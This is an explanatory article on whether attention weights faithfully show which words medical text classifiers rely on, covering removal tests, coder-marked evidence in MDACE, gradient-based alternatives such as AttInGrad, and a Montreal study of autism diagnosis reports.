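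Length doesn't show direction, though, so a map of the lengths would colour "denies" and "fever" the same in the pneumonia example. Recovering the sign of each word's effect requires the classifier's θ, and in Mistral-7B a normalisation step and a feed-forward network also come between the last attention layer and the classifier. Some methods use gradients to trace the effect through these steps.

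In November 2026, *Beyond Attention Maps* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) directly compared attention weights and value vectors in a medical experiment. The researchers used pairs of scans of the same patient, one taken with a contrast agent and one without. Contrast can make a tumour visible that is hard to see on the plain scan. They gave both scans and the same question to two models that accept images, Qwen3-VL and Google's MedGemma, and selected the questions that a model answered wrongly from the plain scan and correctly from the contrast scan. The attention maps for the two scans were very similar even though the answers differed.

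The team then swapped either the attention weights or the value vectors of the image between the two runs, in all layers, and left the other unchanged. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy on liver scans.

| Model | Exchanged | From contrast to plain scan | From plain to contrast scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | Weights | +22.4 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-VL | Values | +37.6 | −24.9 |
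| MedGemma | Weights | +34.8 | −12.3 |
| MedGemma | Values | +57.8 | −32.1 |

Swapping the values had a larger effect in every comparison. The values from the contrast scan still raised Qwen3-VL's accuracy by 32 points when the team added noise to its attention weights.

The design somewhat favours the values. Both scans show the same organs in the same places, so a model gains little by attending to different regions, and the useful difference is in what those regions look like. The weights also mattered, since exchanging them alone corrected a good number of answers. This result is for images, and the proportions may differ for text, but something similar could happen in a clinical note. "Chest pain on exertion" and "no chest pain on exertion" could draw the same attention to "pain", with the difference between the two patients entirely in the value vector.

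### Mixing across 32 layers

The state at "cough" passes through 31 layers before it reaches Mistral-7B's last attention layer, and each of them could have added information from earlier words. Brunner and colleagues used gradients to measure this kind of mixing in transformers and found that tokens mix heavily but remain largely identifiable, although less so in later layers. A final-layer weight on "cough" therefore applies to a state in which the word is probably still identifiable, but the information the classifier uses may have come from "productive" or from an earlier sentence.

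The same team's proof that different weights can give a head the same output applies to texts with more tokens than a value vector has numbers. Mistral-7B's value vectors have only 128, so the proof covers almost any clinical note. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) disputes part of that analysis and proposes value vectors as long as the token's state, which would raise the limit from 128 to 4,096 tokens in a model of Mistral-7B's size. This design is an option for people training a new model, but not for those fine-tuning an existing one.

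Attention rollout tries to trace the weights back through all the layers to the original words. Abnar and Zuidema introduced it in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020). For each layer ℓ, it averages the weights over the heads into one grid W_ℓ and mixes this grid equally with the identity matrix I:

A_ℓ = ½W_ℓ + ½I

R = A₃₂ A₃₁ … A₁

The identity matrix represents the part of a token's state that each layer carries over unchanged. The last row of R assigns each input token a share of the last token's final state, and the shares sum to 1.

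Rollout scores agreed more closely with gradients and with the effect of blanking out words than raw attention did. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020), which proposes a rival gradient-based method, objects that Abnar and Zuidema compared rollout only with raw attention and never tested it against a standard independent of the model.

Rollout has a serious defect when a decoder has a strong sink, because it attributes almost all of the final state to the start token, which has no content. Suppose that every word gives 0.60 of its attention to the start token in every layer, as in the pneumonia example. After one layer, rollout leaves the words a combined share of 1 − ½ × 0.60, or 0.70. The start token attends only to itself, so any share that reaches it stays there. The words' share falls to 0.49 after two layers and to 0.70³², about 0.00001, after 32 layers,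 which leaves 99.999 per cent with the start token.

Real heads are less uniform, and a developer can remove the start token and rescale the remaining weights, but the underlying mistake would remain, because rollout treats a weight on the sink as if it moved information. The sink's value vector is so short that this weight hardly changes the word's state. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore uses rollout only to describe how attention weights propagate, and doesn't claim that it tracks the exact changes in a transformer's states.

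### Which layer, which head and which row

The counting rule in *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision* gives 34 × 34 × 4, or 4,624, candidate attention maps for Mistral-7B, and someone who wants a single map has to choose among them.

Attention maps usually use the last layer, which may be a bad choice for Mistral-7B. Yu and colleagues found that the last layer of Llama2-7B-chat attended mostly to nearby tokens, whereas the attention sinks were concentrated in the middle layers. If Mistral-7B is similar, a map of the last token's attention in that layer will highlight the end of the note, wherever the evidence is. In a discharge summary, the end may be follow-up instructions and a signature.

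Oskin has evidence that useful long-distance attention in Mistral-7B happens before the last layer. Most of the model's local attention helped very little to predict the next word in novels. The heads that helped most found an earlier occurrence of the current word and copied what came after it. Oskin selected 16 such heads on one half of the novels and 16 on the other half. Thirteen heads appeared in both selections, all in layers 15 to 22. When the model had to retrieve a fact planted far back in a long text, its attention to that fact peaked at layer 15. These results are for predicting words, and a diagnosis may depend on other heads. But a map of the last layer alone would leave out all 13 of the heads selected twice.

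The last token's final state is the sum of its starting vector and the outputs of 32 attention layers and 32 feed-forward networks, so the last attention layer supplies only one of 64 additions. If attention in layer 15 had already copied information about "productive cough" into that state, the model could use it without later heads attending to those words again. A map of last-layer attention could then show little or no weight on the words that determined the prediction.

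Choosing a head is no easier, because few heads have a single function. In Oskin's census, one function, such as attending to the previous token, accounted for nearly all the non-sink attention in only 1 of the 1,024 heads. In the median head, the main function accounted for 23 per cent. A developer who displays a head that highlights "fever" and "cough" therefore can't assume that the head's function is to find symptoms. Averaging over the heads avoids having to choose one, but it gives the same weight to a head that does almost nothing as to one that changes the prediction.

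The choice of row is harder if the model writes the diagnosis as text, as Llama 3 did in the study of anaesthesia risk. The model predicts the first word of its answer from the last token of the prompt. Later words of the answer have their own rows, which can include attention to the diagnosis the model has already written. A map from one of those rows may reflect how the model finishes its sentence more than how it chose the diagnosis.

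Even the last token's row of attention weights covers only the direct routes to that token. The word "fever" may have influenced the model's representation of "infection" later in the note, and the last token may then have attended to "infection". A heatmap of the row would colour "infection" and leave "fever" blank. The rows for all tokens would include the indirect route, but a 2,000-token note has about two billion weights.

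### A classifier that learned almost nothing

An attention map can be computed even if the model has no medical knowledge. In *LLMs Underperform on Classifying Anxiety and Depression Using Therapy Conversations* (2026), researchers at Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, fine-tuned version 0.1 of Mistral-7B on psychotherapy transcripts. They labelled each of 3,503 sessions for anxiety, depression, both or neither, according to the main concern recorded by the clinician, and used 80 per cent of the sessions for training. They removed words such as "anxiety" and "depression" from the text so that the models couldn't simply rely on them. The fine-tuning changed only 0.58 per cent of the parameters.

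Mistral-7B showed no significant learning during training. Its AUC was 0.507, where 0.5 is chance. It got both labels right for 8.7 per cent of the sessions, compared with the 25 per cent expected from tossing a coin for each label, possibly because it assigned both conditions to nearly everyone. A support vector machine, a much older method, used word counts and dictionaries of emotional language. It had an AUC of 0.705 and got both labels right for 54.9 per cent. The best version of RoBERTa, an encoder similar to BERT, reached 0.756 and 56.6 per cent.

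Mistral-7B may have failed because of the training method rather than an inability to do the task, since the smaller transformers did learn something from the same transcripts. The labels were also rough, because a session about one main concern can contain plenty of material on another. Removing the key words took away some of the evidence too.

The study includes no attention maps, but the software could have produced one for every session, because a classifier computes attention weights whether or not it has learned anything. Some of the most heavily weighted words in a therapy transcript might well be about sleep, crying or a divorce, and a psychiatrist could find them reasonable grounds for a diagnosis that the model had in effect guessed.

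The researchers gave the model up to 8,192 tokens, and version 0.1 has the sliding window. If their software applied it, the last token could not attend directly to the first half of the longest transcripts, so the maps could not have highlighted anything the patient said there.

As with ClinicalBERT, comparing attention maps from before and after fine-tuning would have helped show whether the pattern of coloured words was left over from the model's earlier training.

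## Whether attention finds the words a medical prediction depends on

Mistral-7B does so much processing between a highlighted word and the class score that we can't tell from the architecture alone how well attention weights track what a prediction depends on. The weights might still track it well in practice. The usual test is to remove words from the text and run the classifier again.

### Two scores from removing words

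DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2020) standardised such tests in *ERASER*, a collection of text datasets in which people had marked the words that justify each label. Let p(x) be the probability of the predicted class for a text x, and let r be the words an explanation highlights. The two scores are:

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the predicted probability when the highlighted words are removed, and sufficiency is the drop when only those words are kept. A faithful explanation should therefore have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

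The pneumonia classifier from the earlier example gave its four-word note a probability of 0.80. The table shows scores for three possible explanations. The scores are calculated on the assumption that, when words are removed, the weights of the remaining words grow until they sum to 1 again and the words' states don't change.

| Highlighted words | Probability without them | Comprehensiveness | Probability from them alone | Sufficiency |
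|---|---|---|---|---|
| productive, cough | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.88 | −0.08 |
| cough | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.88 | −0.08 |
| denies, fever | 0.88 | −0.08 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

Highlighting "cough" alone scores as well on sufficiency as highlighting "productive" and "cough" together, but much lower on comprehensiveness, because "productive" can still support the prediction when "cough" is removed. So an explanation can be sufficient for a prediction and still omit a word that supports it equally. A clinician who wants to know whether the prediction would change without the highlighted words needs comprehensiveness.

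An attention map ranks every word in a note, so researchers usually remove the top-ranked words in several steps and average the results. *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records* (Edin, Borgholt and colleagues, 2024) also divides each drop by the original probability and counts any rise as zero. Calculated this way, the comprehensiveness of "productive" and "cough" would be 0.38, and that of "denies" and "fever" would be 0. The division makes notes with different probabilities easier to compare, but setting rises to zero means that a word that counts against the diagnosis scores the same as one that has no effect.

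### Texts the classifier never saw

The main objection to these tests is that removing words creates texts unlike any the classifier saw in training, such as a discharge summary that never mentions the main illness. If the probability falls, the missing words may have mattered, or the classifier may be reacting to the unusual text. The objection applies more strongly to sufficiency tests, which can reduce a summary of thousands of words to a few dozen.

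Removal can also reverse the meaning of a note, as it does when "denies" disappears from "denies fever".

Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2021), in *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*, made the same objection to LIME. They cite Slack and colleagues (2020), who exploited LIME's use of altered inputs to build racist or sexist models that got harmless-looking explanations.

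The objection weakens these tests but doesn't make them worthless. Many researchers replace the words with a mask token instead of deleting them, which keeps the other words in place. They can also remove the same number of other words for comparison. If removing the highlighted words lowers the probability much more, the effect is unlikely to be due only to the gaps making the text unusual. That could still be part of the reason, because a note without its medical terms probably differs more from the text the classifier was trained on than a note without its function words.

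### Words that professional coders marked

Researchers can test attention without altering the text by comparing the words it highlights with words that people have marked as evidence. This measures plausibility, because the marks show what a person would base the medical code on, which may not be what the classifier used.

Medical coding has the best data for this comparison. *MDACE* (Cheng, Jafari and colleagues, 2023) is the first public dataset that links medical codes to the words supporting them. Professional coders marked 3,934 passages in the records of 302 hospital stays from MIMIC-III, following the rules for hospital billing. A second team marked 5,563 passages in the records of 52 of those stays, following the rules for billing doctors' services. The average passage is about two tokens long.

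The hospital team marked enough evidence to justify each code and could ignore later mentions, as coders do at work. The other team tried to mark all of the evidence. If a summary mentions hypertension four times and the coder marked only the first mention, an attention map that highlights the third is scored as wrong. Cheng and colleagues therefore also used a score based on whether the words match, regardless of their position.

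Even professional coders often disagreed at first. Each team tested its agreement on three patients' records, using Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level of agreement expected by chance. The hospital team started at 0.53 and the other team at 0.24. Much of the disagreement came from marking the same evidence in different places or from codes that billing doesn't require. After the coders reviewed each other's work, both teams scored above 0.95.

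The coders also found evidence for only 45 per cent of the codes that MIMIC-III lists for the hospital stays. More than a third of the stays had no operative note, which is where a coder would look for a procedure. A classifier trained on these labels therefore has to predict many codes whose proper evidence isn't in its input. It may learn to predict them from indirect clues, and a faithful explanation would then have to highlight words that no coder would mark.

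Cheng and colleagues trained CAML, the convolutional network with separate attention weights for each code, three times. They compared the words whose attention weight exceeded a threshold with the words coders had marked in discharge summaries. The F1 score, which would be 100 per cent if the two sets matched exactly, averaged 21 per cent, with a standard deviation of 12 points because one of the three models did far better than the other two. Attention in EffectiveCAN, a newer convolutional network, scored 36 per cent, or 48 per cent when the words' position was ignored.

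A low score like CAML's doesn't show whether the attention weights missed the words the classifier used or the classifier used the wrong words.

### A simpler model that imitates the classifier

Wood-Doughty and colleagues instead looked for a simpler model that people could interpret. They started from DR-CAML, a version of CAML that also learns from the official descriptions of the codes. For each of 8,922 codes, they trained a linear model on word counts to predict the probability DR-CAML would give, without using the true codes. Each linear model has a coefficient for every word, and these coefficients serve as the explanation.

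On new discharge summaries, the imitation's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.79 with DR-CAML's predictions and a Kendall's τ of 0.61, so the two ranked about 80 per cent of pairs in the same order. An ordinary logistic regression trained on the true codes correlated negatively with DR-CAML on both measures. The imitation reproduced DR-CAML's yes-or-no decisions less well, with a micro-F1 of 0.42. This is probably in part because the team applied a cut-off of 0.5 without first converting the imitation's scores into proper probabilities.

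Wood-Doughty and colleagues call the imitation faithful because its predictions resemble DR-CAML's, but a clinician needs to know which words DR-CAML depends on. Two classifiers can make the same predictions from different words, as when one relies on a cough and the other on azithromycin. The imitation is also a linear model, so it has to give "fever" the same coefficient after "denies" as anywhere else, while DR-CAML can take neighbouring words into account. The team did not remove the words the imitation had found from the notes and run DR-CAML again, which they would have had to do to show that DR-CAML depends on those words.

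Wood-Doughty and colleagues compared the plausibility of the explanations. Each method picked a 14-token snippet from each of 99 of the discharge summaries that Mullenbach and colleagues' physician had rated. The physician hadn't seen the new snippets, so Wood-Doughty and colleagues trained a classifier on his old ratings to predict how he would have rated them. The classifier rated 65 of the imitation's snippets as informative, 48 of DR-CAML's and 44 of CAML's.

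This result is weaker evidence against attention than it looks, because the stand-in for the physician was right only 67 per cent of the time on snippets it hadn't seen. When the team allowed for that uncertainty, the range was 39 to 59 snippets for the imitation and 34 to 52 for DR-CAML. They concluded only that the imitation's explanations are at least as plausible as those from attention. Neither set of figures shows which method is more faithful to DR-CAML.

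### Attention, gradients and their product

Edin and colleagues tested attention much more directly, by comparing a classifier's explanations with the MDACE marks in 61 discharge summaries. The classifier uses a RoBERTa encoder trained on medical text to turn a summary into one state per token, then applies a final attention layer with separate weights for each code. They trained it ten times from different starting values.

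One rival to attention multiplies each token's input vector x_i by the gradient of the code's score f with respect to that vector. The length of the result is the token's importance. Edin and colleagues found that this method and attention often made different mistakes, so they multiplied the two and called the product AttInGrad:

importance of token i = α_i × ‖x_i ⊙ ∂f/∂x_i‖

Here α_i is the token's attention weight for the code, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Suppose a comma has an attention weight of 0.30 and a gradient score of 0.02, while "pneumonia" has 0.10 and 0.40. Attention ranks the comma first, but AttInGrad multiplies the two scores, giving 0.006 for the comma and 0.040 for "pneumonia", so it ranks "pneumonia" first.

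The table gives results for the ordinary version of the classifier, which had no human marks to learn from. The last column counts the codes for which no token scored high enough to be highlighted.

| Method | Match with coders' marks (F1) | Standard deviation over ten trainings | Nothing highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 36.6% | 5.3 | 21.1% |
| Input × gradient | 31.6% | 1.2 | 9.5% |
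| Integrated gradients | 31.9% | 3.2 | 5.2% |
| DeepLIFT | 31.2% | 1.5 | 9.1% |
| AttInGrad | 41.5% | 3.2 | 3.0% |

Attention matched the coders' marks better than integrated gradients or DeepLIFT, which both measure a word's effect by comparing the text with an empty or neutral baseline, so it clearly isn't noise. Random scores reached only 0.4 per cent, and attention rollout was hardly better at 3.1 per cent.

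More importantly, AttInGrad was more faithful than attention when Edin and colleagues masked the highlighted tokens. It also beat the gradient methods on comprehensiveness, although its sufficiency was slightly worse than theirs. AttInGrad multiplies the attention weights by a gradient score, which should not have helped if the weights already ranked the words by how much the prediction depended on them. The weights contain useful information about which words matter, but the gradients add more.

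This comparison is more convincing than the one for ProtoPatient, because all the methods explained the same classifier. Edin and colleagues couldn't include LIME and SHAP in the full comparison because these took about 45 minutes per summary on a powerful graphics processor.

They also compared different classifiers, but those results are harder to interpret. AttInGrad had its best faithfulness scores on a classifier that the team had trained to keep its predictions when about 90 per cent of the tokens were masked. Its sufficiency score there, where lower is better, was half that of attention in a classifier trained on the coders' marks. But that training prepares a model for this test, so the better score may reflect the training more than the explanation. In the same paper, the team criticised earlier studies for comparing different models by a closely related score.

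### Information stored in punctuation

Attention often went to tokens with no letters or digits, such as asterisks, brackets and line breaks. These made up 32 per cent of the tokens in the test summaries but only 6 per cent of those in the coders' evidence. Among the ten trained classifiers, those with more of these tokens in their top five scored lower on both plausibility and comprehensiveness.

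Edin and colleagues suspect that this punctuation carries information, unlike an attention sink, which would pass on almost nothing. The encoder can copy the meaning of a passage into the state of a nearby comma, where the final attention layer picks it up. Training does not penalise the choice of position, so one version of the classifier may use a comma and another a line break. A high weight on the comma would then correctly show where the final layer got its information, but not which words that information came from.

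This would also explain the poor comprehensiveness. Masking the comma leaves the words that supplied the information in the input, and the encoder may be able to store that information in another token.

A display could ignore punctuation. When Edin and colleagues set the scores of punctuation tokens to zero, attention's match with the coders' marks rose from 36.5 to 40.2 per cent. AttInGrad's match rose from 41.5 to 42.4 per cent and was still slightly higher, so the gradient score must do more than filter out commas. Hiding a comma also doesn't show the reader which words the information in it came from.

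In the same experiments, training attention on human evidence raised its match with the coders' marks from 36.6 to 42.2 per cent, while the match for input × gradient rose only from 31.6 to 32.0. The accuracy of the codes didn't improve either. If the classifier had begun to rely on better evidence, the gradient methods should have shown it too. Edin and colleagues therefore think that the training mostly improved the attention map and changed little about which evidence the classifier used. They could not prove this without a perfect explanation method to compare with.

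### How close the highlighted words come to the evidence

An F1 score of around 40 per cent is low partly because near misses count as errors. In *The Anatomy of Evidence*, Beckh, Studeny and colleagues (2025) asked how useful the highlighted words would be to a professional coder who only needs to find the right part of the summary. They applied AttInGrad to two of Edin and colleagues' classifiers, one trained with human marks and one without, using the same 61 summaries.

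For the classifier trained on human marks, AttInGrad highlighted at least one correct token in roughly 80 per cent of cases. Exact matches were much rarer and tended to be short, well-defined terms such as "anemia" and "osteoarthritis". Two of the researchers read the cases with no match and found that about half of the highlighted words meant the same as the coders' evidence but appeared elsewhere in the text.

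Beckh and colleagues chose the two classifiers with the best explanation scores from a set of fifty, so a hospital that trains its own should expect somewhat worse scores. The 80 per cent figure is also for AttInGrad, not attention alone, and it measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

The human marks are an uncertain standard. Beckh and colleagues looked at 331 cases in which Cheng and colleagues' two teams assigned the same code to the same document. The sufficient evidence should be part of the complete evidence, but it was a strict subset in only 55 cases. This count may leave out cases in which the two were identical, but it still suggests that no explanation method could match both teams' marks perfectly.

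Some mismatches show why a plausibility score can mislead. AttInGrad sometimes highlighted a drug along with the disease, such as "acyclovir" with "shingles". If the classifier used "acyclovir" to predict shingles, the highlight was faithful, but the score counts it as an error because the coders didn't mark it.

The evaluation also used different cases from the ones a clinician would most want to check. It covered every code the coders had assigned, whether or not the classifier predicted it, and in more than a third of the 586 cases the classifier had missed the code being explained. It included no false alarms, because the coders had marked no evidence for codes that didn't apply. Doctors had found most of ProtoPatient's highlights relevant even for false alarms, so explanations that match the coders' evidence for correct codes could still mislead a clinician when the code is wrong.

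A newer kind of model can identify evidence without an attention map. In *From Documents to Spans*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to write out the supporting passages from a document and then the codes that follow from them. They trained it on about 200,000 short passages paired with codes and only 248 complete documents with marked evidence.

Nearly 99 per cent of the passages the model wrote were exact quotations from the record. On MDACE, 74.5 per cent overlapped with the coders' evidence by at least one token, and 54.2 per cent overlapped by more than half. The model's micro-F1 for the codes was 0.57, compared with 0.55 for the best earlier system.

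Zhang and colleagues describe MDACE as a way to evaluate the faithfulness of evidence, but by Jacovi and Goldberg's definition these figures measure plausibility. Another of their experiments is closer to testing what the model depends on. When they trained on complete documents only, having the model write the evidence first raised the micro-F1 from 0.37 to 0.44. Writing the evidence therefore seems to help the model choose codes, but this doesn't show that a particular code depended on the passage written beside it. One could test this by deleting the passage from the record, or changing the quotation before the model writes the code, and seeing whether the code changes.

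### Attribution methods disagree too

Bastings and Filippova argued in 2020 that researchers who want to learn which input words a prediction depended on should use attribution methods, which were designed for that, instead of attention. An attention weight describes one step of the computation, and the state it applies to may already contain information from many words. Attribution methods, such as computing gradients or blanking out one word at a time, measure how the input words affect the model's output.

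The argument is sound but limited, and Edin and colleagues' punctuation results illustrate the problem well. The advice would be more useful if attribution methods agreed with one another, but on transformers they often don't, as Neely and colleagues had found for DistilBERT.

Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification*, repeated the comparison with a newer encoder and medical text. The model, DeBERTa-v3, sorted abstracts into five groups of diseases without any training on the task. The researchers explained its predictions with SHAP, LIME, input × gradient, blanking out single words, and attention multiplied by its gradient. They took the 20 most important tokens from each method and measured the overlap between two lists A and B with the Jaccard index:

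J(A, B) = tokens in both lists / tokens in at least one list

The average overlap between pairs of methods was 0.27, which means eight or nine tokens in common for two lists of 20 different tokens. SHAP and LIME overlapped most, at 0.31, and SHAP overlapped least with the attention-based method, at 0.19. On an abstract about inflammation of the jaw, from a vague category for general conditions, LIME and the blanking method had an overlap of only 0.04.

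These figures come from five abstracts, one for each category, all of which the model had classified correctly. Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues suggest that the methods agree more when the model is more accurate, since the vague category had the lowest agreement and by far the lowest accuracy. But with one abstract per category, the difference could just as well come from the particular texts. The study also didn't include raw attention weights, so it can't show how attention alone would have compared.

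Even agreement between the methods wouldn't prove them right. For an abstract about children learning to speak after corrective surgery, "flap", presumably the surgical kind, was the only token on all five lists. The model may have depended on it when it classified the abstract as "nervous system diseases", or all five methods may have made the same mistake. Only a removal test could help to decide, and Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues left those tests for later work.

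A 2026 study published by JMIR reported a correlation of 0.367 between SHAP and integrated gradients. Importance scores from GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.032 or less with each method. If GPT-4o's scores had been a good guide to what the classifier used, they should have correlated more strongly with at least one of the two. Asking a language model which words mattered therefore does not obviously resolve the disagreement between SHAP and integrated gradients.

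Someone choosing a method learns more from which one does best in a removal test on the same classifier than from which ones agree. In Edin and colleagues' experiments, a combination of attention and gradients did best.

### Scores with the wrong sign

Removing a word can also show whether it counted for or against a prediction. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) used this as a simple test in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*. They removed the part of the input with the highest importance score and checked whether the model's confidence moved in the direction the score implied. If removing a word with a positive score raises the confidence, that is a violation.

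In the four-word note, "cough" has the highest attention weight, and removing it lowers the probability of pneumonia from 0.80 to 0.73, so the attention map passes the test. Removing "denies" would raise the probability to 0.84. If "denies" had the highest weight, the test would fail the map, because the map would present the best evidence against pneumonia as the main reason for predicting it.

Liu and colleagues found violations in most of the methods they tested. Raw attention was especially prone to them, which is expected because attention weights can't be negative. Some methods meant to improve on attention have the same problem. AttInGrad multiplies an attention weight by the length of a vector, which can't be negative either, so it also can't separate words that support a prediction from words that oppose it.

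This matters a good deal in clinical notes because doctors write down what they have ruled out. A removal test that counts every rise in probability as zero, like Edin and colleagues' version, won't reveal the mistake either. To catch it, a developer has to check whether the probability rose or fell, as well as by how much.

### Maps that change when the model is retrained

Attention doesn't reliably produce similar explanations when a classifier is retrained. This matters to a hospital that retrains its classifier on newer notes and expects much the same explanations as before. In Edin and colleagues' experiments with ten almost equally accurate classifiers, attention-based explanations varied about three times as much between trainings as gradient-based ones. CAML had earlier shown the same weakness, producing one good map out of three.

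These are differences in the average match with the coders' marks, so they probably understate how much the maps change. Two versions of a classifier could highlight different words in every summary and still have the same average. A direct test would compare the highlighted words in the same summary across all ten versions.

With only ten trainings, chance can also affect the results. When Edin and colleagues repeated part of the work on 242 summaries, attention looked much better under one type of training than it had before. They attributed this to chance, because none of the ten classifiers trained that way happened to be unusually bad. A 2025 study retrained 1,000 attention models, but these were LSTMs for clinical time series, such as repeated measurements, so it can't show how much the colours on a written note would shift between trainings.

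Attention maps varied much more across the ten retrained classifiers than the gradient methods' results did. This variation doesn't prove that each map is unfaithful, since the classifiers may depend on different words. But most of the extra variation in the attention maps probably comes from where the encoder happens to store its information, which is of no use to a clinician.

### Decoders that classify clinical notes

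None of the experiments above tested attention weights in a decoder that classifies clinical notes. CAML and EffectiveCAN are convolutional networks, and Edin et al. and Díaz Esteban-Herreros et al. used encoders. Zhang et al. used a decoder, but they evaluated the evidence it generated, not its attention weights.

The results for encoders may not carry over to Mistral-7B. Edin and colleagues' classifier has a final layer with one set of attention weights per code, and the prediction uses only the weighted average from that layer. They warn that attention and AttInGrad may behave differently in models whose final layer has several heads and adds its output to an existing state. Mistral-7B's final layer has both features, so its attention weights may do worse in a removal test, but this is an untested guess.

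This test would not be hard to run. Mistral-7B has no mask token, so a researcher would have to delete words or replace them with neutral ones, leaving the start token in place. For each note, the researcher could remove five different amounts of text according to each of six rankings: attention in the last layer, attention in a middle layer, a gradient method, AttInGrad, word frequency and random order. With the original note, that makes 31 runs, which would take about 70 seconds at the speed of Chen and colleagues' Llama 3 classifier.

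## Attention as evidence of how clinicians diagnose autism

A team in Montreal used attention to study how clinicians diagnose autism, whereas most of the research so far used it to study a classifier. In *Cell* in March 2025, Stanley, Rabot and colleagues described a language model that predicts from clinical reports which children will receive an autism diagnosis. They treated the sentences singled out by the model as evidence of what clinicians base their diagnoses on, and argued that the official criteria put too much weight on social difficulties.

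That conclusion follows from the attention weights only if the highlighted sentences are the ones the prediction depended on, the classifier relies on the same things as the clinicians, and those things are a good guide to what should define autism.

### One clinic and 1,080 people

No blood test or brain scan can diagnose autism, so clinicians compare a child's behaviour with criteria in the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's manual. As Leroy, Bisht and colleagues (2025) explain in *Deep learning for autism detection using clinical notes*, a child must have deficits in all three social areas: back-and-forth interaction, nonverbal communication, and relationships. The child must also show at least two of four other features: repetitive movements or speech, insistence on sameness, unusually intense interests, and unusual reactions to sounds, textures or other sensations.

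The Montreal data consisted of 4,272 records of 1,080 people assessed for autism at one specialised clinic. According to Psychiatric News (2025), 79 per cent were male, their average age was 7, and 429 received an autism diagnosis. The records were referral reports, assessment reports or both. IVADO's *Autism* (2026), an article from a Montreal AI research consortium, adds that the reports were in French and that their writers had 5 to 20 years of experience and were not told to follow the DSM-5. The reports didn't state the diagnosis, which physicians reached later by consensus.

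The classifier therefore had to separate children with autism from children who were only suspected of having it. Answering "not autism" every time would be right for 60 per cent of these people, so that is the baseline for any accuracy figure. There were about four records per person, so a fair test keeps all of one child's records in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise, the model may just be matching records from the same child.

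The team compared the sentences most predictive of autism with the DSM-5 criteria. These sentences closely resembled the criteria for repetitive behaviour and sensory reactions, and special interests also ranked high. As Psychiatric News reports, the sentences had no overlap with the social criteria.

### Scoring whole sentences

According to *Using LLMs to better understand autism diagnosis*, by Mila, the Quebec AI institute where some of the team work, the team took language models already trained on large amounts of general text and added a separate attention module that scores whole sentences. A sentence such as "he lines up his cars for hours" makes sense by itself, unlike most word pieces in an ordinary attention map.

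Attention over sentences usually works like the pooling layers described earlier, with one weight per sentence instead of one per word. If the encoder processes each sentence alone, a sentence's vector contains nothing from its neighbours. That removes one of the worst problems with word maps, where the state at a comma can hold information from a whole passage. But it also means that the vector for "this happens several times a day" doesn't include what "this" refers to.

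Training requires only one diagnosis for the whole report, an approach called multiple instance learning. Pathologists' software also uses this approach, dividing a tissue slide into hundreds of patches but using a single label for the slide.

### The count of "flapping"

The most quoted figure from the study is that the word "flapping", for the hand movement, appeared 21.5 times as often in reports on children who received an autism diagnosis as in reports on those who didn't. IVADO presents this number alongside the language model's findings, but it can be calculated by counting words and has nothing to do with attention.

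The ratio of 21.5 comes from a word count, so objections to attention weights don't affect it, but it is a narrower result. It could mean that the word appears in 43 per cent of one group's reports and 2 per cent of the other's, or in 2.15 and 0.1 per cent. In the second case, the word would be useless for nearly every child. The count also covers only one word, so it can't be used to rank repetitive behaviour against social difficulties, which clinicians describe with hundreds of phrases.

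### From a sentence's weight to the prediction

*Rethinking Attention-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Whole-Slide Pathological Image Classification* (2024) makes the same point as the pneumonia example, that a weight alone doesn't give an item's contribution. In an autism report, "he seeks out other children and holds their gaze" could get a high weight because it is strong evidence against the diagnosis. A ranking by weight alone wouldn't separate such sentences from evidence for autism. The team may well have accounted for this, since Mila describes the selected sentences as those most indicative of autism.

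Low weights are harder to interpret than high ones, and the claim about social criteria rests largely on sentences that didn't rank high. Chraki, Marza and colleagues (2026), in *CAR-MIL*, tested how well attention identifies evidence for and against a label, using sets of handwritten digits in which they knew the role of every digit. In one task, the label depended on whether a set contained an 8, a 9, both or neither. An ordinary attention model predicted the labels with an AUC of 99.1 per cent, and its weights scored 86.8 out of 100 at identifying supporting digits. But when the researchers treated low weights as a sign of opposing evidence, the average score for both kinds of evidence was only 53.1. A version they trained with a second set of weights for opposing evidence reached 89.7.

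A social sentence near the bottom of the Montreal ranking might have been irrelevant to the classifier, or it might have been evidence against autism. If the model used good eye contact to rule out autism, social behaviour affected its predictions even though no social deficit appears among the top sentences for autism.

In *Is Attention Interpretation?*, Haab, Deutschmann and Rodríguez Martínez (2022) studied a problem much like the DSM-5 rule. They built sets of 250 items in which some labels required one important kind of item and others required two kinds together. They checked whether attention separated the important items from the rest. The table shows the percentage of models whose attention did this poorly.

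| Items | One kind needed | Both kinds needed | Both needed, 20 models averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 5.3 | 69.3 | 15.3 |
| Handwritten digits | 1.3 | 12.3 | 6.0 |
| Tumour cells | 6.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |

Attention was less reliable in every case when the label needed both kinds. An autism diagnosis requires social deficits and repetitive or sensory features, so a ranking that contains only one of them is hard to trust unless many retrained models produce it. Accuracy is a poor indicator of reliable attention. On the simplest random-number task, all the selected models classified perfectly, but their attention ranged from good to very poor. Haab and colleagues recommend averaging attention across many models, which helped a lot.

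These tasks are artificial, and real sentences are richer than digits. Most of the models that needed only one kind of item also had sensible attention, so the Montreal ranking isn't necessarily noise. The ranking also fits the word count for "flapping", which doesn't depend on attention.

The team could learn more from a deletion test. They could remove the sentences about repetitive behaviour from one copy of every report and the same number of sentences about social behaviour from another, then compare how much worse the predictions become. Retraining the classifier on each version would also show whether the social sentences contain useful information that the original model did not use. Mila's account attributes the choice of sentences to the attention module and mentions no such test.

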